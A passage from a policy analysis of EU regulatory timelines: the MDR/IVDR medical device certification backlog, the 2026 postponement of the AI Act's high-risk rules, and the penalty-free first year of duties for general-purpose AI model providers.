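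Individual cases did not get faster either. In February 2026, 62% of notified bodies said that a new quality-system certificate took 13 to 18 months from contract signing. When the certificate also covered a product, 51% gave the same range, 31% said 19 to 24 months and 10% said longer. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, an August 2025 summary of an earlier round, reports that 29% of notified bodies said 19 to 24 months.

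The last column of the table understates the queue. About 9,700 of the 32,898 applications were for changes to existing certificates, and only about 9,700 of the certificates were first-time ones. Subtracting those certificates and 989 refusals from the roughly 23,200 new applications leaves about 12,500. Notified bodies issued about 2,800 first-time certificates in the year to February 2025, and at that pace they would need four and a half years, until the second half of 2030, to clear them. The true queue is probably shorter than that, because the surveys still count applications that manufacturers have withdrawn or moved to another notified body. Even so, the estimate runs so far past the final deadline of December 2028 that the notified bodies may well miss it.

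### Slow certifiers and incomplete files

The shortage of notified bodies explains only part of the delay. According to IPN, manufacturers account for 58% of the time it takes to get a certificate and notified bodies for 42%. Of the 52 notified bodies authorised under the MDR, 38 said in February 2026 that half or fewer of the applications they received were complete. Incomplete files were the second most common reason for refusing an application, after products that the notified body was not authorised to assess. Notified bodies cited their own lack of resources in only about 6% of refusals.

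Those figures come from the notified bodies, which have an interest in blaming their customers. The surveys also leave out anything before a formal application, so they would miss a manufacturer that a busy notified body turned away over the phone. Some files were probably incomplete because nobody had yet told manufacturers clearly what a complete one contained.

The diagnostics market suggests that a lighter workload helps notified bodies certify products faster. Only 19 can certify under the IVDR, but each has about 180 applications, compared with more than 600 under the MDR. By February 2026 they had issued 68 certificates per 100 applications, compared with 55 for devices. A quarter of them finished a combined quality-system and product certificate within a year, compared with 8% under the MDR. But only 5 of the 19 said that more than half of their applications were complete, about the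 same proportion as under the MDR, so manufacturers send poor applications even when notified bodies have less work.

The IVDR also depended on EU reference laboratories, which must check the riskiest tests, such as those for HIV and hepatitis, and test batches of them before sale. The laboratories became available only in October 2024, more than two years after the regulation began to apply. By February 2026 notified bodies had certified 578 products in the four categories that the laboratories then covered, according to the Austrian institute, and routine batch testing was running for 193 of them. Notified bodies arranged tests elsewhere for some of the other batches.

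### How manufacturers used the extra time

Manufacturers could put off complying with the new rules by renewing an old certificate just before the cut-off. Certificates lasted up to five years, and notified bodies could issue them under the old directives until May 2021. When the Commission proposed the 2023 extension, it counted nearly 23,000 old certificates, of which about 17,000 were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. A rush to renew would produce this pattern, but the MDR would also produce it to some extent, because it ended every old certificate by May 2024, whatever its original term.

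Manufacturers also applied late. The 2023 extension protected only those that applied for a new certificate by 26 May 2024 and signed a contract with a notified body by September 2024. Between February and June 2024 they filed 5,563 applications, compared with 2,578 in the previous four months and 2,050 in the next four. From October 2024 to February 2025 they filed only 452. Nearly six in ten of the applications filed by June 2024 came after lawmakers agreed to the extension.

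Some manufacturers may have been ready years earlier but filed late because they could not find a notified body to take their application. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* described notified bodies as having long been under pressure to do more assessments than their resources allowed. But a general shortage of certifiers would spread applications out rather than produce a spike in the last few months before a deadline.

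Other companies cut their product ranges. More than half of EU device companies had done so in response to the MDR and IVDR, according to a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, reported by RAPS. In a 2022 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, about half of manufacturers said they were giving the EU a lower priority when choosing where to first seek approval for new devices.

The industry had a reason to report bad news, since it was asking for changes to the law. The EY study avoids that weakness because the Commission paid for it, but it probably still relies on companies' own accounts. A smaller product range also does not necessarily mean a shortage. A company that drops three of its twenty catheter sizes may cause no harm if a competitor sells them, but a single withdrawal can matter a great deal if the device treats a rare heart defect in newborns and nobody else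 makes one.

There is much less independent evidence on shortages. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report for health ministers, states that shortages and withdrawals of critical devices emerged once the rules began to apply, but gives no numbers. Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices* likewise mentions "the unavailability of certain medical devices". Governments had little data because manufacturers had no general duty to warn them before they stopped supplying a device. That duty began in January 2025 and covers cases where the interruption could seriously harm patients or public health. It is fairly certain that some important devices became unavailable, but nobody has shown how many, or how many patients were affected.

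### The case for and against the extensions

By June 2024, a month after the old certificates were originally due to end, notified bodies had received almost 26,000 applications and issued 8,900 certificates. Without the extension, manufacturers would have had to stop selling thousands of devices that had become no more dangerous. Hospitals cannot always switch quickly, since surgeons train on particular implants and the instruments often fit only one brand. But the extension also kept devices with weaker clinical evidence in use for longer, which harms patients only if some of those devices are unsafe.

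Critics can object that the extensions put companies that complied on time at a disadvantage. At the 8% return assumed earlier for late GDPR fines, a manufacturer that paid 100 for certification in 2025 instead of 2021 spent the equivalent of about 74 in 2021, and sold the same device in the meantime. The manufacturer that paid on time got nothing in return for paying earlier. Each extension also makes another seem more likely, and in the earlier worked example on waiting, a modest chance that the duty would disappear was enough to make delay cheaper. In 2028, patients could still be receiving devices certified under rules that lawmakers decided to replace eleven years earlier.

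Lawmakers reduced that reward in 2023 by requiring an application and a contract, and the spike in applications in the spring of 2024 suggests that the requirement worked. But it could not make notified bodies decide faster or stop manufacturers from sending incomplete files. A company that filed a weak application in May 2024 got the same protection as one with a good file ready.

The disagreement is about whether lawmakers could have protected only the devices that patients would have missed. The MDR already lets a national authority permit an uncertified device when public health requires it. Authorities could have used that power for the newborn's heart catheter and let the certificates lapse for products with many substitutes. But they would have needed to know which devices had no substitute, and nobody had that information in 2023, so a general extension was reasonable. Another would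 be much harder to justify now that manufacturers have to report the risk of harmful interruptions.

The Commission's evaluation in 2024 and 2025 also found problems that more time could not solve. According to the Council, these structural problems significantly affect the availability of devices, the competitiveness of manufacturers and innovation. The law firm Crowell's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro* adds that the evaluation found safety benefits as well as high and often disproportionate costs. Small and medium-sized companies make up about 90% of the industry, and most employ fewer than 50 people, so a fixed certification cost is spread over few products.

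### Published guidance and approval times in the US

American data offer better evidence on whether clear requirements speed up approval. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) uses about 30 years of records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to compare how long approval took for the first high-risk device of each kind and for those that followed it.

First devices took 34%, or 7.2 months, longer than followers, which implies roughly 28 months for first devices and 21 for followers. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier research on medicines had found the opposite, an advantage for companies that went first.

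The FDA might take longer to approve the first device of its type because the technology is unfamiliar, or because nobody has yet settled what evidence the application should contain. Stern found that approval times depended little on how novel the technology was, but fell meaningfully once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that type of device. She also found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that delays hurt them most. Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* reports her suggestion that regulators could reduce uncertainty by publishing timely guidance.

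The FDA did not choose devices for guidance at random. It may have written first about products it already understood, whose approval times might have fallen anyway. The lack of a link with novelty reduces this concern but does not remove it.

Stern's result fits the MDR closely in one respect, because almost every manufacturer that applied in the first years was a pioneer in her terms. Most devices in the European queue were old products facing new requirements, so the paperwork was unfamiliar even though the technology was not. Earlier guidance on clinical evidence would probably have shortened certification for these manufacturers. Like the technical standards that AI developers still lack, it would have been more useful before companies did the work than after.

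The FDA is a single agency, while the EU relies on more than 50 competing certifiers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) notes that these certifiers interpreted the same requirements differently and that their timelines often had no clear rationale. Guidance can reduce those differences, but it does not increase the number of trained auditors.

### Time limits for notified bodies

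Manufacturers had deadlines from 2017, but notified bodies got their first EU-wide ones in May 2026, through that implementing regulation. A notified body must review an application and sign the contract within 30 days of receiving a complete file. It then has 120 days to audit the quality system and 90 days to verify the product, normally in parallel, and 20 days to issue the certificate, for a total of 170 days. The limits apply from 25 February 2027, according to the consultancy QbD Group's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977*, almost ten years after lawmakers adopted the MDR.

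The new time limits are paused while a notified body waits for answers from the manufacturer, up to four times during the audit and four during the product check, so they would shorten certification less than they appear to. If a certificate now takes 13 to 18 months after the contract and notified bodies account for 42% of that, their part lasts about 165 to 230 days. The new limits would cut it to 140 days. If manufacturers took as long as before, the whole process would still last about 12 to 15 months.

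A notified body that misses a time limit must continue the assessment and cannot refuse a certificate simply because time ran out. It must also publish how long its cases take, so manufacturers can compare notified bodies and avoid the slow ones. Publishing these times will put little pressure on slow notified bodies while all of them have queues. MedTech Europe's *New EU rules* (2026) welcomed the limits as a short-term measure and called the wider reform the priority.

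### The reform proposal

The Commission published that reform on 16 December 2025. It would remove the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates and create faster routes for breakthrough devices, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) adds that it would write time limits for assessments into the regulations. Well-established technologies would face lighter requirements. As with the MiFID II postponement, the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, because it considered that the main features of the law would stay the same.

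National governments broadly support the proposal, but several told the Council that lower fees for small manufacturers could threaten the finances of notified bodies, especially small ones. That could lengthen the queue the reform is meant to shorten. Others worried about the combined effect of so many simplifications on safety.

Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the MDR and IVDR revisions on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's text. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members run notified bodies and earn money from those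 checks, though the breast implant case shows why the concern is not only commercial.

In June the Council expected the full Parliament to vote early in 2027, and Parliament and the member states must then agree on a final text. The deadline for the riskiest older devices is the end of 2027. A manufacturer with an unfinished application therefore has to decide whether to pay for a certificate under the present rules or wait and hope that the new rules take effect before the deadline.

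## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules: missing standards and new dates

The law postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were due to apply on 2 August. By contrast, when lawmakers extended the old medical device certificates in 2023, manufacturers still had more than a year before the deadline. Companies selling high-risk AI systems in the EU had known the likely outcome since May, but any that stopped preparing then were relying on an amendment that lawmakers had not yet passed.

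### How the Act sorts AI systems

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the final text appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024. It sets stricter rules for riskier uses. It bans a few practices outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk systems must meet a long list of requirements before companies can sell them. Companies have lighter duties for chatbots and image generators, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or artificial content. Most other AI systems face no new rules. Lawmakers added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

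In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some but not all of the AI Act's dates.

| What applies | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain AI practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Governance, most penalties, duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most other rules, including transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
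| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one supervised test programme ("sandbox") per country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
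| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The time to prepare for the rules on the listed uses, counted from the Act's adoption in June 2024, grew from almost 26 months to almost 42. For regulated products it grew from almost 38 months to almost 50, twice what the GDPR allowed.

### High-risk systems and their providers' duties

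An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, and that product needs an independent check before sale. A system can also be high-risk if its purpose is on the Act's list, which includes ranking job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness, deciding who gets into a school, marking exams and helping the police to assess evidence. A system on the list is exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but its provider must document that judgement and register the system.

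Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The provider must run a risk-management process, check its training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, and design the system so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it. It must also have a quality management system, monitor how the product performs after the sale, and report serious incidents. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Organisations that use the systems also have duties. For example, an employer must tell workers before it uses a high-risk system on them.

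Before selling a system, the provider must also show that it complies. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses compliance itself, and only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside certifier, called a notified body. A shortage of certifiers like the one that delayed medical devices is therefore unlikely to delay hiring software.

### Why providers wanted standards

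The Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It does not specify what error rate is appropriate for software that ranks CVs, or whether the provider should measure it separately for men and women. A harmonised standard can turn such a phrase into procedures and tests. CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, write the standards. The European Commission then checks them against the Act and, if they meet its requirements, cites them in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. After that, the law presumes that a provider following the standard complies with the duties it covers.

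Providers do not have to use the standards. A company can design its own tests from the Act and defend them, but it bears the risk that a regulator will disagree. A large bank with a legal department can probably accept that risk, but a start-up with twelve employees may not find a customer willing to share it.

Missing standards also affect who checks a system. The provider of a biometric system may assess it without a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them, called common specifications. Some product laws likewise let manufacturers skip the outside check if they follow standards. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they keep that option only if they also follow standards covering all the AI requirements. If the rules had started without standards, more companies would have needed a notified body when few,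 if any, were ready to assess AI.

### The standards bodies' missed deadlines

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Lawmakers finished the Act a year after the request, so the drafters began work without a final text. In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the standards would be ready only in 2026. The Commission updated its request in June anyway and set a new deadline of August 2025, which they also missed.

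In a post, Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the number and complexity of the standards, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the need to reach agreement in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the boards of both bodies adopted in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next edition.

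Several members of the technical committee warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. The shortcut also creates a risk of rework for companies, because a provider that builds its procedures on the first edition may have to change them for the second. In the earlier worked example, the prospect of such rework made waiting attractive. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the organisations develop the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

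The Commission announced the first harmonised standard on 19 October 2026, two and a half months after the rules were originally due to apply, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. It helps providers organise their internal procedures but does not specify how accurate a CV-ranking tool must be. The Parliamentary Research Service found that the other standards were still in development on 21 October.

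EN 18286 was cited in the Official Journal about a year after its public consultation began. At that pace, a draft that enters consultation in December 2026 would become usable in December 2027, just as the rules for the listed uses begin. One standard is a weak basis for a forecast, and later ones could move faster because the Commission has now been through the process once. Still, even with the extra 16 months, companies could easily have little time between a finished standard and the new deadline.

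The original Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, and the amending Regulation 2026/1744 lists late guidance among the reasons for the postponement. The Act also required the Commission to write a binding template for providers' monitoring plans by the same date. The amendment replaces this with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply. Makers of regulated products should get guidelines on combining the AI Act with their sector's rules by 1 August 2027, a year before the rules apply to them.

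### National authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise AI systems, and the European Commission warned that it could take legal action against those that did not. Germany missed the deadline. Its digital ministry was still working on a draft law dated 11 September 2025, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

The number of states that met the deadline for designating national authorities is uncertain, partly because some had named them only in draft laws. In January 2026, five months after the deadline, an IAPP tracker still listed some authorities as designated, some as awaiting designation and others as unidentified. Lawmakers cited the delays in designating authorities as a reason for postponing the rules.

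A company can obey a law before its country has a regulator. But national authorities also designate notified bodies, the organizations that certify AI systems, so a government that is late in appointing its authority delays their designation too.

### From a moving date to a fixed one

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other compliance tools. Once it confirmed that these were ready, the rules would apply six months later to the listed uses and twelve months later to regulated products. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, sets out the proposal and the reactions to it. Each group also had a final date, so for the listed uses the rule was

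application date = the earlier of (confirmation + 6 months) and 2 December 2027.

If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards were ready, the rules would have applied to hiring software from 1 September 2027. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would have changed nothing, because the final date would have come first.

Linking the dates to the standards addressed a problem with MiFID II and the medical device rules, whose dates arrived before firms had what they needed to comply. It would have given companies some time with the finished standards, if they came early enough. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the link for that reason. The telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place.

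Parliament's committees rejected the moving date because it created too much uncertainty, and voted 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, for fixed dates, according to PPC Land (2026). Member states' governments had taken the same position a few days earlier. The law firm Reed Smith reported that the EU's data protection authorities also questioned whether a moving date would undermine legal certainty. Companies would have learned the date only six months ahead, which is little time to hire staff and test products.

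A moving date would also have given some companies an incentive to delay the standards. Industry experts sit on the committee that writes them, and a late standard would have postponed their employers' duties, at least until the final date. Fixed dates remove that incentive, though nobody has shown that companies delayed the drafts on purpose.

Lawmakers fixed the start at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the latest dates possible under the Commission's proposal. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for the same dates. The proposal would have tied the start to the standards, but with only one standard finished by October 2026, the rules might well have started on those dates anyway. Now nothing links the start to the standards. The preamble says only that the Commission should ensure that the supporting measures are in place "in due time".

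Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* records the member states' approval on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. With the usual twenty-day wait, it would have entered into force on 13 August, eleven days after the high-risk rules were due to apply, so lawmakers cut the wait to three days.

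### What started in the meantime

The Commission and national authorities began to enforce the rules that already applied, along with the new transparency duties, on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers whose image, audio or text generators were already on the market got until 2 December to mark their output as artificial. The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period, but lawmakers cut it to four months.

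Lawmakers also added two bans that the Commission had not proposed. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans cover general image generators if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with them and the provider has not built in adequate safeguards. People and organisations that use an AI system to make such material also break the law.

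Companies had about five months to prepare for these bans. A ban on a narrow practice is easier to apply than a set of duties for every hiring and exam-marking tool, and the makers of "nudification" apps have no legitimate business to protect. But providers of general image generators must judge which safeguards are adequate without a harmonised standard, a problem much like the one that justified the delay for high-risk systems. The preamble gives them examples, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Lawmakers evidently thought a page of explanation was enough given the urgency of the harm.

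The amendment also changed some of the duties. Machinery makers will follow their own sector's law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to it by 2 August 2028. AI that serves only convenience, performance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. As with MiFID II, a company that prepared early might find that it had prepared for duties that no longer applied.

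Some products must be checked by an outside organisation called a notified body. Lawmakers tried to avoid the shortage of these bodies that delayed medical devices. Notified bodies that already certify products can assess the AI inside them for 18 months from 27 July 2026, and must apply for an AI authorisation by 28 January 2028. But the rules for AI in products apply only from August 2028, six months after this temporary power lapses. A body that applies at the deadline would have about half a year to get its authorisation before manufacturers must comply, whereas the first one under the medical device rules qualified 21 months after lawmakers adopted them. A new single application for both product and AI authorisation should help.

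### The arguments over the delay

Supporters of the delay argue that companies could not reasonably comply with requirements that nobody had yet explained. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, made this argument in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026). It added that postponing the rules would give lawmakers more time to examine whether the Act works in practice. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, also considered the longer timeline reasonable.

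The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs. Businesses will probably still spend much of that money later. A postponement saves a company money permanently only if it avoids rework or the duty shrinks in the meantime. As with the MiFID II delay, the Commission published no separate impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical. It therefore did not compare the savings with any estimate of how the delay might harm job applicants or borrowers.

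Experts and members of Parliament expressed regret on the day the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). The European consumer organisation BEUC and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the delay, and the latter called the whole package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". After EU countries and lawmakers reached a provisional deal in May, critics described it as Europe caving in to large technology companies (Insurance Journal, 2026, *EU Countries, Lawmakers Clinch Provisional Deal on Watered-Down AI Rules*).

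The EDPB, which brings together national data protection regulators, and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, expressed concern in a joint opinion (2026) about postponing core rules while AI was changing so quickly. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original timetable and, if that was not feasible, to keep the delay as short as possible, according to DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026).

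Only some of the high-risk duties needed a technical standard. A provider can hardly prove "appropriate" accuracy without an agreed way to measure it, but an employer can tell its staff that software is evaluating them, and a public body can assess how a system affects people's rights, without a standard. Lawmakers postponed these duties along with the rest, as they had MiFID II's conduct rules. The argument for introducing the duties in stages was stronger for the AI Act than for MiFID II, because the AI Act's duties fall on different organisations. The employer that informs its workers is usually not the company that builds the software, so few firms would have had to do the work twice.

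The Commission could also have written common specifications, which the Act allows when the standards bodies miss a deadline, but it did not. Writing them would have taken scarce staff and might have produced worse rules than the committee's. Still, the Commission knew in spring 2025 that the standards would be late, 16 months before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply, and in April its spokesperson was already talking about temporary alternatives.

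People still have some legal protection until the new dates. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions about individuals, and discrimination law applies to an employer whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. But these laws mostly help after the harm, and an applicant has to suspect discrimination first. The high-risk rules would have made the provider look for bias before selling the system. Campaigners have now turned to the rules that remain, and in November 2026 civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced AI.

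### How ready companies were

The evidence on companies' readiness is thin. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about how they were dealing with the coming standards. Such interviews can identify the difficulties that companies, especially small ones, face, but not what share of companies would have been ready in August 2026, which would take a representative survey like the one Bitkom ran of German firms before the GDPR. The interviews also date from March 2025 or earlier, before the proposal to postpone the rules could have affected companies' plans.

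In reply to the Commission's call for evidence in autumn 2025, several business representatives asked for later dates. Small and medium-sized companies asked more for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance than for changes to the law. These respondents chose to reply, and many had an interest in the outcome, so their answers are a poor measure of readiness. But if the smaller companies meant what they wrote, later dates without earlier guidance will not help them much.

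### Systems sold before the new dates

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The amendment clarified that this exemption covers a type and model, not just the individual copies already sold. A vendor that first sells a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must meet them all.

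The original Act set the cut-off for this exemption at 2 August 2026 for every high-risk system. The cut-off has moved to the new application dates, so the exemption also covers systems launched during another 16 months for the listed uses and another two years for regulated products. As early as 2021, the data protection authorities had objected to exempting existing systems.

The exemption's importance depends on what counts as a significant change. Software vendors often update their products, and many hiring tools now rely on language models that the models' developers replace within a year or two. If regulators treat a new model as a significant change, most exempt systems will soon have to comply. If they treat it as routine maintenance, the exemption could last as long as the product. A strict reading would also give vendors a reason to keep using an old model even when a newer one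 makes fewer mistakes, just as the American exemption for old coal plants gave owners a reason to keep them running.

Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system has not changed. A private employer or bank that keeps an unchanged system has no such deadline.

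## The EU AI Act's general-purpose model rules: a year of duties without penalties

Companies that build the large models behind chatbots and many hiring tools have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025. The 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk rules did not change that date. But the European Commission could not formally investigate or fine these companies until 2 August 2026, so for a year they could break the rules without risking a fine.

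### Duties in 2025, powers in 2026

Lawmakers wrote the delay into the article that sets the Act's timetable. The chapters on general-purpose models and penalties took effect on the same day in August 2025, except for Article 101, which lets the Commission fine model providers. That article and the Commission's powers to investigate took effect a year later. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, has the same dates. This grace period was unusual because the law set it and left the regulator no choice.

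The maximum fine, as under the high-risk rules, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*). The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the amendment also left that deadline unchanged. Models released from 2 August 2025 onward got no grace period. Unlike the exemption for older high-risk systems sold to private companies, the grace period for earlier models ends on a fixed date even if the model never changes.

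### What providers have to do

The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, according to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025). Every provider must document how it built the model, for regulators and companies that build products on it. Providers must also adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

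Some models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning they could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models, for example because of their capabilities or number of users. Providers of these models must notify the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them. They must test the models, protect them against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over the model among these risks.

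The training summary is the only document required of every provider that the public is sure to see. Regulators receive the technical documentation only when they ask for it, and until August 2026 the AI Office could not force providers to comply with its requests. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told a member of the European Parliament that requests would "become mandatory" only then.

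### A voluntary code in place of penalties

In the meantime the Commission relied on a voluntary Code of Practice that turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. The Code was due in May 2025 but came out in July, before the Commission had published its guidance on which companies the rules covered, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. That guidance followed shortly before the duties began.

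Companies had less than 14 months between the Act's adoption and the first duties, compared with almost 25 months under the GDPR, and they spent nearly all of that time without the Code. The Code's lateness mattered less than the delays to guidance for the high-risk rules, since a company that needed the autumn of 2025 to catch up could not be fined for the delay. Because only the penalties were postponed, the duties were in force and the AI Office had a legal basis for asking companies about their progress.

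The Commission gave companies two reasons to sign the Code. Together with the AI Board, which represents the member states, it confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. It also promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they kept to the Code. These assurances are weaker than the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard, but they let companies know in advance what the regulator will look at.

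Euronews reported that 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the rest "overreach", while Meta rejected the whole Code as too restrictive, according to the news site TechInformed. The first list included no Chinese developers. A year later, Meta had still not signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

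A company that refuses to sign the code of practice must still comply with the Act. Meta has to show in some other way that it complies, and so does xAI for transparency and copyright. xAI's choice is odd if it objected to the cost, because the chapter it accepted requires the most work.

According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, the Commission also planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientific experts until its full powers arrived. But when it announced the start of enforcement in August 2026, it wrote that the 60-member panel had only "recently held its first meeting". Individual members may have been able to raise concerns earlier, but a panel that first met so late probably did little to fill the enforcement gap.

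### What providers did during the year

Supervision in the first year was informal. The AI Office promised to work closely with providers, particularly signatories of the Code, according to EUbusiness. Companies launching new models were expected to "informally collaborate" with the Office's technical staff (SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, called the Office's approach "very cooperative" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

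Outsiders can see little of what companies did in response. Under the Code, signatories with the most advanced models agree to send the AI Office a safety report before launch, but to publish a summary only where that helps manage the risks. Companies kept publishing system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. OpenAI and Anthropic had done so for years before the duties began, so the cards are not evidence that the rules changed anything.

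The Act also does not require an independent audit. In November 2026 a group of civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, the letter asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example about computing power and test results. Economists could measure the GDPR's effect within days because any researcher with a browser can see a website's cookies, but nobody outside an AI company can measure its compliance in that way.

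Companies had a reason to release models before 2 August 2025, because those models got two extra years to comply. The best-known launches of that month don't suggest a rush, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Two launches are weak evidence, though, and a proper test would compare the number of releases before the date with the usual pace, as economists did for truck sales. It would also have to allow for the Commission's view, in its 2025 guidelines, that later versions built on the same original training run are the same model. Under that view, a company could argue that a model launched in August 2025 was a version of one released before the cut-off.

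A company also had little to gain from rushing. In the earlier worked example, complying cost less than ignoring a rule only if the chance of a penalty was above 13%. For conduct confined to the first year, that chance was close to zero, so a company that did not want to comply could wait until August 2026.

In autumn 2026, the AI Office gave its first known verdict on what the largest developers had prepared. It judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over about safety incidents were insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. The verdict did not cover the companies' routine paperwork, so it does not show how many of the 26 signatories were ready.

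### The Commission's new powers

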